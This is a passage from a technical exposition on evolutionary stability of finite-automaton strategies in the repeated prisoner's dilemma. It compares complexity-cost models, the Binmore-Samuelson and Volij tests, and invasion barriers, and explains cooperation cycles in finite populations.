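| ALLD | Fails. TFT also earns 0 against ALLD, and earns 2 against TFT, where ALLD earns 0. | Passes. Every machine that ties with ALLD has more states. |
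| TFT | Fails. ALLC ties on both payoffs and has one state fewer. | Fails. ALLC ties against TFT and has one state fewer. |
| TAT-FOR-TIT | Passes. | Fails. Some two-state machines tie with it in every comparison. |

TAT-FOR-TIT passes Binmore and Samuelson's test. A mutant can earn at most 2 against it, and earns 2 only if the two end up cooperating forever, in which case TAT-FOR-TIT also earns 2. Mutants can't average more than 2 against each other either, because two copies of the same machine always make the same move, so each gets 2 or 0 in a round. A smaller mutant would have the advantage if payoffs were equal, but the only smaller machines, ALLD and ALLC, both earn less than 2 against TAT-FOR-TIT, so their size doesn't count.

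### Why only full cooperation passes Binmore and Samuelson's test

Binmore and Samuelson proved that a population survives their test only if its outcome is utilitarian, meaning that the players get the highest possible joint payoff. In the donation game, the machines must eventually cooperate in every round, although they may defect in the opening rounds.

Van Veelen and García outline the main reason, which is that a mutant can use its opening move to identify its own kind. Suppose machine A passes the test but earns less than 2 against itself. A has no unused states, because a copy without them would tie on both payoffs and be smaller. So whatever a partner does, A ends up in a state that it also visits when it plays against itself.

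A mutant can open with the move that A doesn't open with. If its partner is an A player, the mutant then behaves as A would from the state A has moved to. The two settle into the same loop as a pair of A players, and the odd opening doesn't affect the average payoff. If the partner also makes the odd opening move, both cooperate forever. The mutant therefore earns as much against A as A does, and it earns 2 against other mutants while A earns less against them, so A fails the test.

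TFT does exactly this to ALLD. It opens with cooperation, defects forever if the partner defected, and keeps cooperating if the partner cooperated.

The argument requires an endless game, in which a single unusual round does not change a strategy's payoff. At δ = 0.9, that round lowers TFT's payoff against ALLD by 0.1, so TFT and ALLD no longer tie and ALLD passes both tests.

Binmore and Samuelson extended their result to populations that contain several machines at once, where again only utilitarian outcomes survive. They needed this extension because their test allows machines that tie with TAT-FOR-TIT to persist alongside it.

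### Why only always-defect passes Volij's test

Volij's proof also uses a mutant that is hard to distinguish from the common strategy. For any machine A with two or more states, there is a second machine with the same number of states that makes the moves A would make against itself, whatever its partner does. This neutral mutant ties with A in every comparison, so A fails Volij's test, which requires it to win at least one.

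For TAT-FOR-TIT, the look-alike is a machine that defects once and then cooperates forever, whatever its opponent does. The tie allows an indirect invasion because ALLD earns 3 against the look-alike. This is a reason to fail a strategy even when the mutant does no better.

Volij therefore also considers families of strategies that survive as a group, whatever their proportions. All members of a family must do equally well against one another, and each must resist invasion by every strategy outside the family. A family that contains TAT-FOR-TIT must also contain its look-alike, which ALLD can invade. The same reasoning applies to every machine with two or more states. ALLD can also invade ALLC directly, so the only surviving family is ALLD alone.

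Volij reaches the same result for players who deliberately choose good replies. In this model, players can use only machines up to some maximum size. In each period, every player looks at what a few randomly chosen others did in the previous period and picks a machine that does best against that sample, choosing at random if several are equally good.

Sooner or later, all the players happen to choose the same machine. The best reply to any single machine that uses the fewest states is never larger than that machine, so from then on the players can make a sequence of choices in which their machines never grow. Along this sequence, either the machines shrink to one state or everybody happens to choose a machine that ignores its partner. In either case the best reply is ALLD, and once everybody plays ALLD nobody has a reason to change. The population reaches ALLD with certainty, but Volij's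 proof gives no upper limit on how long this takes, and it relies on a series of coincidences that would be very rare in a large population.

### Rare mutants and tiny costs

The tests give different results for ALLD because they differ in which quantity they treat as smaller, the share of mutants or the cost of a state. Suppose TFT players make up a share ε of a population of ALLD players in the endless game, and each state costs k. ALLD players earn nothing from the game. A TFT player earns 2ε but has one more state, which costs k, so TFT grows if 2ε is greater than k. With k = 0.01, TFT needs more than 0.5 per cent of the population to grow.

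TFT eventually grows if the share ε stays fixed while k shrinks towards zero, which matches Binmore and Samuelson's conclusion about ALLD. It eventually declines if k stays fixed and ε shrinks towards zero instead, which matches Volij's. Swinkels and Samuelson (2003), in *Evolutionary Stability with Lexicographic Preferences*, show that in general the two concepts differ in the order in which they take these limits. The order doesn't affect whether ALLC can invade TFT, because ALLC has an advantage of exactly k among TFT players, whatever ALLC's share.

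Whether TAT-FOR-TIT survives depends mainly on how the test treats ties. If Volij's test let a strategy survive when a mutant tied with it in every comparison, TAT-FOR-TIT would pass. So would ALLD and machines with almost any average payoff between 0 and 2, much as David Cooper found for a small fixed cost per state. If Binmore and Samuelson's test did not allow such ties, no machine would pass. Each set of survivors therefore depends on both the order of the comparisons and the treatment of ties.

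Volij objects that no one who maximised expected utility could have the preferences that Binmore and Samuelson's order implies. He compares two machines. The larger has three states and cooperates until its partner has defected twice, then defects forever. The smaller has two states and defects until its partner cooperates, then cooperates forever. Any pair that includes the larger machine ends up cooperating, while two copies of the smaller one defect forever.

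If everybody else has the larger machine, both machines earn 2 and a player should prefer the smaller one. But if even one partner in a million has the smaller machine, the larger one earns more and a player should prefer it instead. So in a contest between just these two, a population of the larger machine passes Binmore and Samuelson's test, even though every member would rather have the smaller one.

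This objection has force if players really have lexicographic preferences, but much less if the tie-breaking cost stands for a tiny positive one. With a cost of k per state, the smaller machine saves k and loses 2 in each meeting with its own kind, so the two machines do equally well when the smaller one has a share of k/2. As k goes to zero, so does that share, and in the limit everybody has the larger machine. Swinkels and Samuelson prove more generally that every strategy that passes Binmore and Samuelson's test is the limit of equilibria of nearby games with continuous preferences.

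The same difficulty arises outside repeated games. Heller (2014), in *Language, Meaning, and Games*, examined a model in which a cost of lying that matters only when payoffs are equal seemed to make only the efficient outcome stable. He showed that the result came from the sudden jump in preferences, not from the small cost of lying.

No real population has infinitely rare mutants or infinitely small costs. Van Veelen and García associate Binmore and Samuelson's order with low costs and small populations, and Volij's with higher costs and large populations.

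### What happens when the population moves

Neither test describes how a population changes over time. In *Dynamic Stability in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma Played by Finite Automata*, Schlag (1993) studied Binmore and Samuelson's question using the replicator equation, with a continuation probability below 1 and a small positive cost k for each state of an automaton. He looked for asymptotically stable sets, which are sets of population mixes to which the strategy shares return after any sufficiently small disturbance.

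Schlag's initial result agrees with Volij's. ALLD is the only pure strategy that belongs to such a set. TAT-FOR-TIT does not, because of similar strategies that Schlag, following Binmore and Samuelson, calls toothless. They start cooperating just as TAT-FOR-TIT does but never punish a later defection. They earn the same as TAT-FOR-TIT and have the same number of states, so a series of small disturbances can make them common.

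A third machine can then exploit them. It defects in the first two rounds and keeps defecting until its partner defects too, after which it cooperates. Toothless players never defect again, so it exploits them forever. TAT-FOR-TIT players punish it in the third round, and the two cooperate from the fourth round on. With the standard payoffs, δ = 0.9 and k close to zero, the exploiter does better than the others once the toothless machines exceed about 7 per cent of the population.

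ALLD's stability is also fragile, because its invasion barrier against Grim, like the one against TFT, shrinks toward zero as games get longer and the complexity cost per state falls.

Schlag therefore asked what happens if the population is never entirely free of earlier mutants. Under the replicator equation a strategy can become very rare but never disappears, so some exploiters should always remain. Whenever toothless machines become too common, the exploiters multiply at their expense. TAT-FOR-TIT players lose payoff to exploiters only briefly in each game, so they gain on the toothless machines. The exploiters then decline again because they have few machines left to exploit.

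When exploiters are present from the start, TAT-FOR-TIT forms a stable set together with its close variants and a limited share of toothless machines, provided that δ is close enough to 1 and, with the standard payoffs, k is below 1 − δ. This set also withstands much larger disturbances than ALLD does. As δ approaches 1, the share of other strategies that the set is guaranteed to absorb approaches one sixth of the population in the standard donation game, while the corresponding share for ALLD goes to zero.

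Schlag's results thus agree in part with each static test. TAT-FOR-TIT can last, as Binmore and Samuelson concluded, but only because rare exploiters limit the spread of similar strategies that don't retaliate, and ALLD remains stable against small enough disturbances. He also proved that for long games and small costs, no pure strategy is stable in this sense except ALLD, TAT-FOR-TIT and one close variant of TAT-FOR-TIT. That proof assumes that a player gains more by defecting on a cooperator than by defecting on a defector. In the donation game both gains equal c, so the proof does not rule out other stable strategies there.

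## A fixed cost for every state

Under a tie-breaking cost, a machine with a thousand states beats a machine with one state if it earns a millionth more. A fixed cost makes payoff and simplicity trade off against each other. The fitness of strategy A when it plays strategy B becomes

U(A, B) = Π(A, B) − k × (number of states in A),

so a larger machine must earn enough to pay for its additional states. With k = 0.01, TFT does better than ALLC only where it earns at least 0.01 more per round.

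Since Π is a payoff per round, k is a charge per round. In a game that lasts five rounds on average, the expected total charge for TFT's second state is 5k. A charge per round fits the cost of attention or upkeep. A one-time cost K, such as that of growing the brain tissue an animal needs, is equivalent to a charge of (1 − δ)K per round, which shrinks as games get longer.

### Many levels of cooperation instead of one

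Cooper (1996), in *Supergames Played by Finite Automata with Finite Costs of Complexity*, replaced the tie-breaking cost in Binmore and Samuelson's model of the endless game with a fixed one. Binmore and Samuelson had found that only full cooperation survives, but Cooper proved a folk theorem. For any payoff between 0 and 2 in the standard donation game, some neutrally stable strategy earns approximately that payoff against itself if the cost per state, k, is small enough.

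The range is wider because the mutant in Binmore and Samuelson's proof now incurs a cost for each of its states. Suppose the common strategy is the four-state machine that defects three times and then alternates between cooperating and defecting, for an average payoff of 1. The mutant needs five states: four to imitate that machine and one for the unusual opening move by which mutants recognise each other. It earns 1 against the common machine and 2 against another mutant.

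If mutants make up a share ε of the population, their fitness is 1 + ε − 5k and the common machine's is 1 − 4k. The mutants gain only if ε is greater than k, which Binmore and Samuelson assume in their test. With k fixed at 0.01, mutants die out if they start below 1 per cent of the population.

Cooper attributed the difference between the two results to the positive cost, but Volij attributes it to the definition of stability. His test, which compares numbers of states before the mutants' payoffs against each other, gives the same wide range with a tie-breaking cost once it allows ties. The example supports him. The mutant incurs the cost of its fifth state in every game but benefits only when it meets another mutant, which is rare. A fixed cost automatically gives the cost of the extra state priority over this rare benefit, while a tie-breaking cost does so only if the modeller chooses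 to.

How small k has to be depends on the level of cooperation. Muhammad and Joseph (2026) calculate such limits for the infinitely repeated game in *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs*. A machine that averages v against itself can have at most 1 + v/k states, because with more, a player would do better to switch to ALLD, which has one state and never averages less than 0. To average 0.1, two copies must cooperate in one round out of twenty. That takes at least 20 states, so k can be at most 0.1/19, or about 0.005.

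Therefore, at any given cost, only finitely many machines are small enough to be in equilibrium, and only finitely many levels of cooperation are possible. Cooper's theorem is consistent with this because it fixes the level of cooperation first and then lowers the cost until a suitable machine is stable.

Full cooperation can survive a much higher cost. Muhammad and Joseph study what they call password machines, which defect for n rounds and then cooperate, but start over whenever the partner makes an unexpected move. To get past the opening, a partner must defect exactly n times and then cooperate. A partner with n states or fewer cannot do this because it sees the same move n times in a row, so it either cooperates too early or repeats a state and keeps defecting.

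The best that such a small partner can do is to play ALLD, which earns b once every n + 1 rounds. The password machine has n more states than ALLD, so it is a best reply to itself as long as

k ≤ [n(b − c) − c] / [n(n + 1)].

With b = 3 and c = 1, the limit is 0.5 for both n = 1 (TAT-FOR-TIT) and n = 2. It falls to 0.42 for n = 3, because the harsher punishment no longer makes up for the additional state. Muhammad and Joseph prove that no other machine sustains full cooperation at a higher cost per state. A limit of 0.5 is high, since it is half the cost of cooperating. Two players who take turns exploiting each other can also continue up to k = 0.5.

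Above k = 2, the only equilibrium is for both players to use ALLD. Muhammad and Joseph conjecture that the same is true for costs between 0.5 and 2. A computer search of every pair of machines with up to two states, using five sets of payoffs, found no counterexample.

### Why a stable cooperator has to defect first

Van Veelen and García worked out how Cooper's theorem changes when δ is below 1, so that opening defections lower a player's payoff. They found that every neutrally stable strategy opens with a defection. Schlag had proved in 1993, for the same fitness function, that every machine that is a best reply to itself opens with a defection.

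The proof uses the payoff a partner can expect from each state of the machine onwards. If the machine is a best reply to itself, it has no unused states, so whatever the partner does, the machine moves to a state it visits in normal play against a copy of itself. Two copies always make the same move, so each round of normal play pays 2 or 0, and no later stretch of play can average more than 2. The partner's prospects are therefore no better after a round that pays 2 than before it, and they improve after a round that pays 0.

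So the state with the worst prospects never comes right after a defection. It is either the opening state or a state that follows a cooperative round. If it follows a cooperative round, a partner who cooperates in that round earns 2 and then faces the worst prospects, while a partner who defects earns 3 and cannot face worse prospects afterwards. The partner does better by defecting, so the machine is not a best reply to itself.

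The opening state must then be the worst one. A machine that opened by cooperating would either cooperate forever, making it ALLC, which ALLD exploits, or later reach a state worse than the opening one. So the machine opens by defecting, and its harshest available punishment is to return to the opening state.

This rules out TFT, Grim and WSLS at any positive k, as well as full cooperation from the first round. With δ = 0.8, the first round carries a fifth of the total weight, so a cooperative strategy can earn at most 1.6 against itself instead of 2.

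### How much cooperation is possible

Van Veelen and García sort the possible strategies by n, the number of times they defect before they first cooperate with a copy of themselves. In the payoffs of the donation game, a neutrally stable strategy that opens with n defections earns between

δⁿ(1 − δ)b / (1 − δⁿ⁺¹) and δⁿ(b − c)

against itself.

The upper bound is the payoff from n rounds of mutual defection followed by cooperation in every later round. A partner who defects in the first cooperative round gains b, and at worst the machine then starts again. The partner can therefore gain b every n + 1 rounds by playing ALLD. The lower bound is this payoff, because a machine that earned less against itself could not keep ALLD out.

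For b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.8, the bounds are:

| Opening defections | Lowest payoff | Highest payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 1.02 |
| 4 | 0.37 | 0.82 |

No strategy that is stable at a positive k earns between 1.28 and 1.33, or more than 1.6. The remaining ranges also contain gaps. A strategy that defects once, cooperates once and then defects again can earn at most 1.34. One that cooperates at least twice in a row after its opening defection must earn at least 1.44, since otherwise a partner would do better to cooperate once and then defect. Van Veelen and García find more equilibria and more gaps when they apply the same reasoning to further rounds.

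As δ approaches 1, the lower bound approaches b/(n + 1) and the upper bound approaches b − c. The ranges for different n then overlap, and together they cover everything between 0 and 2, which is Cooper's result.

Fewer strategies qualify in shorter games. The lower bound must be below the upper bound, which for n = 1 and the standard payoffs requires δ above one half. When δ is between 0.37 and 0.5, a cooperative strategy must defect at least twice before it cooperates, because a single round of defection is too weak a punishment. As δ falls towards one third, more opening defections are needed, and below one third only ALLD qualifies. If the benefit is only twice the cost, a single opening defection is not enough at any δ below 1.

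A two-state machine reaches the upper bound of 1.6 at δ = 0.8. It defects in the first round and then moves to its cooperating state whatever the partner did. It stays there until the partner defects, then returns to its starting state. Two copies earn 0 in the first round and 2 in every later round.

This machine has two states, like TFT, but it uses both when it plays a copy of itself, and it earns 1.6. A mutant that dropped one state would be ALLD or ALLC. Against this machine, ALLD earns 3 in every second round, for a payoff of 1.33. ALLC loses 1 in the opening round and earns 2 afterwards, for a payoff of 1.4. The machine therefore does better than ALLD if k is below 0.27 and better than ALLC if k is below 0.2. TAT-FOR-TIT also earns 1.6 against itself, but ALLC is no threat to it because it never cooperates with ALLC.

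The limit that ALLC sets for the two-state machine is (1 − δ)c, which approaches zero as games get longer. In long games, the opening defection barely lowers an unconditional cooperator's payoff, so a player gains little from being able to defect.

### A copy that never punishes

These strategies are neutrally stable but still easy to undermine. The two-state machine has a look-alike that also defects once and then cooperates, but keeps cooperating even if its partner defects. In a population of these two machines, everyone earns 1.6 and has two states, so no fixed cost per state can remove the look-alike.

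ALLD earns 2.4 against the look-alike, compared with 1.33 against the original. If look-alikes have a share z of the population, ALLD gains when

2.4z + 1.33(1 − z) − k > 1.6 − 2k.

With k = 0.01, ALLD can invade once look-alikes exceed 24 per cent. At the same δ but without complexity costs, TFT can keep ALLD out until ALLC reaches 58 per cent. The two-state machine is more vulnerable because it forgives after a single round of punishment, so ALLD already does fairly well against it.

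Schlag's strategy for exploiting variants of TAT-FOR-TIT that do not punish has an even lower threshold. At δ = 0.8 and k = 0.01, it can invade once those variants exceed about 12 per cent.

The construction in Volij's proof gives such a look-alike for every neutrally stable strategy that cooperates with a copy of itself. Van Veelen and García conclude that none of the cooperative strategies is robust against indirect invasions when k is positive.

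The look-alike is neutral only because the cost depends on the number of states alone. The original has to watch its partner while it cooperates, and the look-alike does not. If watching also has a cost, as people in Oprea's experiment behaved as if it did, the look-alike does strictly better and spreads by selection instead of by drift, which is worse for cooperation. Muhammad and Joseph report that when Banks and Sundaram included transitions in their measure of complexity, the only equilibria left were those in which both players defect in every round.

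### How many reciprocators it takes to displace always-defect

In a population of defectors, a machine that has more than one state and always defects against a copy of itself earns the same game payoffs as ALLD. Its extra states give it a higher complexity cost, so it does worse overall. Only a strategy that cooperates at some point can do better than ALLD, and only if it meets its own kind often enough.

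Suppose TFT has a share ε of the population and ALLD has the rest. In a meeting between the two, ALLD gains b in the first round and TFT loses c, with a weight of 1 − δ. Their fitnesses are therefore

ALLD: ε(1 − δ)b − k

TFT: ε(b − c) − (1 − ε)(1 − δ)c − 2k.

Setting the two equal and solving for ε gives the invasion barrier:

ε = [(1 − δ)c + k] / [δ(b − c)].

The numerator is what a TFT player loses by being different from the others, through the first round and the second state. The denominator is what it gains from meeting another TFT player instead of a defector. For b = 3 and c = 1, the barrier is:

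| | k = 0 | k = 0.001 | k = 0.01 | k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.8 | 12.5% | 12.6% | 13.1% | 18.8% |
| δ = 0.9 | 5.6% | 5.6% | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| δ = 0.99 | 0.51% | 0.56% | 1.0% | 5.6% |
| δ = 1 | 0% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% |

In short games, a small complexity cost hardly changes the barrier, which comes almost entirely from the first-round loss. In an endless game, the first round has no weight, so the barrier is k/(b − c) and comes entirely from the complexity cost. If the complexity cost is a one-time cost K instead of a per-round cost, the barrier is (1 − δ)(c + K) / [δ(b − c)], which approaches zero as games get longer, however large K is.

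To show that the barrier is uniform, van Veelen and García need to cover every other mutant as well. Consider one that first cooperates in round n and has m more states than ALLD. Before round n it behaves exactly like ALLD. In round n it loses at least c to ALLD, and from then on it can average at most b − c against its own kind. The barrier against it is therefore at least

[(1 − δ)c + mk/δⁿ⁻¹] / [δ(b − c)].

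Waiting to cooperate doesn't help the mutant, because it shrinks every payoff that depends on the first cooperative move by the factor δⁿ⁻¹, while the cost of the mutant's states stays the same. TFT, which has one additional state and cooperates at once, gives the lowest value. Grim gives the same value because it earns what TFT earns against ALLD and against itself. ALLC has no additional state, but it doesn't gain on ALLD, whatever its share.

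ALLD thus resists every mutant, however many states it has, as long as the mutant's share of the population is below a single positive threshold. This holds for any δ up to and including 1. ALLD is the only evolutionarily stable strategy at any positive k. ALLC fails because ALLD exploits it, larger machines that always defect fail because ALLD does the same with fewer states, and every other strategy either has an unused state or can be matched by a different machine of equal size that plays the same way against it.

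### What the static result leaves out

An evolutionarily stable strategy has to do better than each mutant, but the margin can be arbitrarily small. ALLD is the only such strategy whether k is 0.1 or one in a billion, but how long a mutant can survive is very different in the two cases.

Suspicious tit-for-tat always defects in a population of ALLD and has one more state than ALLD, so its fitness is lower by exactly k. Under the replicator equation, with one unit of time counted as a generation, its share halves about every 0.69/k generations, which is about 70 generations at k = 0.01 and about 7,000 at k = 0.0001. Meanwhile, its presence can allow cooperative strategies to invade. For example, at δ = 0.8 and k = 0.01, a strategy that cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies its partner can invade once suspicious tit-for-tat makes up about 22 per cent of the population. Selection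 alone would never raise suspicious tit-for-tat to that share, but van Veelen and García point out that at small k such "almost neutral" mutants can still lead to cooperation in a finite population.

The static result may make TFT look worse than it is. TFT isn't an equilibrium at any positive k, but a population playing it can still cooperate for a very long time, because ALLC's advantage over it is only k. If ALLC starts at 1 per cent, selection needs about 490 generations to bring it to 58 per cent, the share at which ALLD can invade, when k is 0.01, and about 49,000 generations when k is 0.0001.

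Van Veelen and García describe the problem as a jump at k = 0. At δ = 0.8, ALLD's barrier is above 12.5 per cent for every positive k. When k is zero, ALLD has no uniform barrier, because mutants such as suspicious tit-for-tat become neutral. TFT isn't in equilibrium when k is positive, but it becomes neutrally stable when k is zero.

A finite population cannot change so abruptly. In the models van Veelen and García use, the probability of each step from one population to the next varies smoothly with k, so the long-run behaviour at a tiny cost must be close to the behaviour at no cost. At small k, therefore, we cannot reliably predict how much a population will cooperate from the fact that ALLD is the only evolutionarily stable strategy. In the published version of their paper, they report that average cooperation can lie anywhere between none and the level without complexity costs, depending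 on k and the population size.

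## Rare mutations in finite populations

A finite population can play ALLD very rarely even when ALLD is the only evolutionarily stable strategy. Rare mutants that do worse than the resident strategy cannot spread in an infinite population, but in a finite one they can still take over by luck, so the population eventually leaves every strategy. How much it cooperates in the long run depends on how long it stays at each one.

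### Waiting for the next takeover

Suppose mutations are so rare that each new mutant's strategy has either died out or taken over before the next mutant appears. Then everybody plays the same strategy almost all of the time. Fudenberg and Imhof (2006), in *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations*, showed that the long-run share of time spent at each strategy can then be calculated from the chances of moving between these uniform populations. With three strategies there are only six such moves, and the chance of each depends on how often the mutant arises and on its fixation probability. The calculation does not include the many possible mixtures of strategies as separate states.

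*How small are small mutation rates?* (2012) shows when this shortcut is safe. For most pairs of strategies, a mutation rate below 1/(N ln N) is enough, which is about one in 460 for a population of 100 and one in 6,900 for a population of 1,000. But if each strategy in a pair does better when it is the rarer one, selection preserves the mixture, and the mutation rate has to be below roughly e⁻ᴺ/√N, which is unrealistically low for all but the smallest populations. This does not happen with any pair among ALLD, TFT and ALLC when TFT has a complexity cost.

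A population of size N with mutation rate μ produces Nμ mutants per generation. If half of them play strategy B, and each has a probability ρ of taking over, the population moves to B after 2/(Nμρ) generations on average. Halving μ doubles the average time the population spends at each strategy before moving to another, but doesn't change the share of time it spends at each. Those shares depend on the relative sizes of the takeover probabilities, so the population can spend most of its time at a strategy that mutants easily displace if they displace the others even more easily.

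### The cycle through three strategies

Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, studied populations that can play only ALLD, TFT and ALLC. Each player's payoff is the sum over a finite number of rounds, m. TFT players also incur a fixed complexity cost, K, that does not depend on m.

ALLD is the only strict Nash equilibrium, meaning the only strategy that does better against itself than every other strategy does against it. The theory of infinite populations therefore favors ALLD.

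Imhof and colleagues found that a finite population cycles from ALLD to TFT to ALLC and back to ALLD. They also found that the population can spend essentially all its time at TFT, even though TFT is not an equilibrium.

TFT must pass its invasion barrier to displace ALLD. In the fixed-cost model, with a one-time cost K and an expected length of m rounds, that barrier is (c + K)/[(m − 1)(b − c)]. For b = 3, c = 1 and K = 1, the barrier is 1/(m − 1), or 10 per cent of the population in a game of 11 rounds and 0.1 per cent in a game of 1,001 rounds. A single TFT player in a population of 100 makes up 1 per cent, which is above the barrier in the longer game.

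Selection is much weaker in the move from TFT to ALLC. Both strategies cooperate in every round and earn 2m, and ALLC is ahead only by K. Reproduction in the Moran process depends on relative fitness, so this advantage matters less as games get longer, and ALLC's chance of taking over falls towards the neutral value of 1/N.

The population then leaves ALLC quickly, because a defector earns much more than the cooperators around it and keeps that advantage as defectors spread. Moves in the opposite direction are extremely unlikely in all but the smallest populations. For example, a defector among TFT players earns 3 over a whole game, while the TFT players earn almost 2m.

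The population goes around the cycle in one direction, so it visits ALLD and TFT about equally often and stays at each until the next takeover. The ratio of time at ALLD to time at TFT is approximately the chance that an ALLC mutant takes over TFT, divided by the chance that a TFT mutant takes over ALLD. Long games lower the first chance and raise the second, so the population spends more time at TFT relative to ALLD.

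### Populations can be too small or too large

Imhof and colleagues stated without proof that cooperation prevails in long games when the population is neither too small nor too large. Fudenberg and Imhof (2008) supplied the mathematics in *Monotone imitation dynamics in large populations*. They assume that individuals change strategy one at a time, that they can only copy strategies already in use, and that the better of two strategies is more likely to gain a player than to lose one. The Moran process and several models in which players copy more successful neighbours meet these conditions.

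Under these assumptions, a takeover probability can depend on population size in three main ways:

| The mutant's strategy | Its chance of taking over as N grows |
|---|---|
| does better at every share | settles at a value above zero |
| always does equally well | equals 1/N |
| does worse until it passes a barrier | shrinks exponentially |

If the number of rounds is fixed, TFT does better than ALLD only when it exceeds a fixed share of the population. In a large enough population, TFT almost never spreads from a single mutant to that share, while the other transitions in the cycle occur at least as fast as under neutral drift. The population therefore spends nearly all its time at ALLD.

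In an endless game without complexity costs, the barrier disappears and the result is the opposite. Fudenberg and Imhof added WSLS to the three strategies and assumed that all mutations are equally likely. They proved that with payoffs like those of the standard donation game, a large population spends two thirds of its time at TFT, one third at WSLS and almost none at ALLD or ALLC.

The two-to-one ratio comes from drift. A population that leaves ALLD arrives at TFT, because WSLS does badly against defectors. From TFT it drifts to WSLS or to ALLC with equal probability, and from WSLS it drifts to TFT or to ALLC. The population therefore leaves WSLS by two routes and reaches it by only one, all at the same rate, so it spends half as much time there as at TFT. If b is at most twice c, ALLD can also take over WSLS, and the population spends all its time at TFT.

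A complexity cost would upset this balance. TFT and WSLS have two states each, so they remain neutral towards one another, but selection would favour the one-state ALLC over both. With 1,000 players, a cost of k = 0.01 and the imitation rule in the worked example below, ALLC's takeover probability is about 1 per cent, ten times that of neutral drift. The population would spend about a tenth as much time at WSLS as at TFT, because it would usually move from TFT to ALLC before it drifted to WSLS.

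Fudenberg and Imhof proved that in finite games, TFT and WSLS keep these shares, to any desired accuracy, over any range of population sizes above a certain minimum, provided the game has enough rounds. The number of rounds needed depends on the largest population in the range. Their example has no complexity cost, but van Veelen and García point out that the theorem also covers the three strategies and the fixed cost that Imhof and colleagues used.

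It therefore matters whether a modeller first makes the game long or first makes the population large. *Cooperation in the Short and in the Long Run* (1991) made a related point about randomness, also using the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Chance can drastically alter long-run behaviour, and its effect can grow as the amount of randomness shrinks. The cycle helps to explain why. Less randomness makes every departure from a uniform population rarer, but departures that go against selection become rarer much faster than those that go with it. In the long run, the population therefore spends nearly all its time at the strategy that is hardest to leave.

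### A worked example with a cost per state

In the endless game, TFT's barrier against ALLD is k/(b − c), or 0.5 per cent when k = 0.01 and b − c = 2. A single TFT mutant exceeds this share only in populations below 200. Van Veelen and García note that in a small population, every TFT mutation is enough to cross the barrier.

That calculation treats the mutant's share of the population as its chance of meeting another mutant. If players never play against themselves, a lone TFT player has nobody to cooperate with and earns k less than the defectors. It can gain its first imitator only by chance, but the two TFT players then earn more than the defectors if the population is no larger than 200.

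In larger populations, more mutants must arise by chance to cross the barrier, but the number can still be small. With 1,000 players the barrier is five individuals, and small groups often grow to that size by chance.

For exact numbers, suppose that whenever two strategies are present, the fitter one is eᵈ times as likely to gain an individual as to lose one, where d is its advantage in fitness. This imitation rule satisfies Fudenberg and Imhof's conditions. If ALLD, TFT and ALLC mutants are equally common and mutations are rare, their method gives the following shares of time at TFT in the endless game with b = 3 and c = 1:

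| Cost per state | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0 | 69% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| k = 0.001 | 69% | 89% | 95% | 91% |
| k = 0.01 | 68% | 84% | 73% | 36% |
| k = 0.1 | 55% | 34% | 1% | 0% |

The population spends most of the remaining time at ALLD. With no cost, larger populations favour TFT, because ALLC's chance of taking over TFT falls as 1/N while TFT's chance of taking over ALLD falls only as 1/√N. With a cost, TFT does best in a population of intermediate size, and that size shrinks as the cost rises.

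With 1,000 players and k = 0.01, a TFT mutant has a 2.9 per cent chance of taking over a population of ALLD players. The chance is 1.0 per cent for an ALLC mutant among TFT players and 63 per cent for an ALLD mutant among ALLC players. If one offspring in a million is a mutant, the population stays at ALLD for about 70,000 generations, at TFT for about 200,000 and at ALLC for about 3,000. ALLD is the only evolutionarily stable strategy here, yet the population plays it a quarter of the time.

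Van Veelen and García regard the move from ALLD to TFT as the key to the cycle. In this example, though, the cost has a larger effect on the move from TFT to ALLC. With 10,000 players, raising k from 0 to 0.01 cuts TFT's chance of taking over ALLD roughly in half, from 1.1 to 0.6 per cent, but raises ALLC's chance of taking over TFT a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 1.0 per cent. The barrier becomes a serious obstacle only when k²N/4 is well above 1, which for k = 0.01 requires a population well above 40,000.

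### When an almost neutral mutant stops being neutral

In a population of TFT players, an ALLC mutant earns more than the residents only by the complexity cost k, and defectors can invade if it spreads. Suspicious tit-for-tat earns k less than ALLD in a population of ALLD players, but if it takes over, it lets cooperators invade. How often such almost neutral mutants take over depends on the size of the population.

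Under the imitation rule in the worked example, a mutant with a constant advantage s in fitness takes over with probability

ρ = (1 − e⁻ˢ) / (1 − e⁻ˢᴺ).

A mutant with one state fewer has s = k, and a mutant with one state more has s = −k. For small k, the result depends almost entirely on the product kN. As a multiple of the neutral probability 1/N, it is:

| kN | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
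| One state fewer | 1 | 1.05 | 1.6 | 5 | 10 |
| One state more | 1 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.03 | 0.0005 |

A cost of 0.01 therefore has almost no effect on selection in a population of ten. It begins to matter with 100 players and determines the outcome with 1,000. Selection has longer to act on the same advantage in a larger population because a mutant's strategy must spread to more individuals before it takes over.

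The table also shows that at kN = 10, a mutant with fewer states is ten times as likely to take over as a neutral one, while a mutant with more states is about two thousand times less likely. Van Veelen and García observe that paths into cooperation usually require machines with more states. A machine that cooperates with its own kind but not with defectors has to identify its opponent and respond accordingly. Paths out of cooperation need no additional states and often remove one. A small complexity cost therefore makes cooperation slower to evolve and quicker to break down.

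ALLC is almost neutral only if players make no mistakes. When they make mistakes, ALLC also gains from not retaliating, and lowering k does not remove that advantage.

### Simulations with every finite machine

A population restricted to three strategies can enter cooperation in only one way and leave it in only one way. Van Veelen and García also simulated populations that could evolve any finite machine. They used the payoffs of the standard donation game with 1 added to each (T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0) and compared four costs per state (0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0) over the whole range of continuation probabilities.

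Cooperation increased with lower complexity costs and longer games. At k = 0.1 there was almost no cooperation, even in the infinitely repeated game. Cooperation is possible in equilibrium at that cost, since TAT-FOR-TIT remains a best reply to itself up to k = 0.5, but the simulated populations mostly did not stay at such a strategy.

As the cost k fell towards zero, average cooperation rose towards its level in the simulations without a cost, with no sign of a jump between a tiny cost and none.

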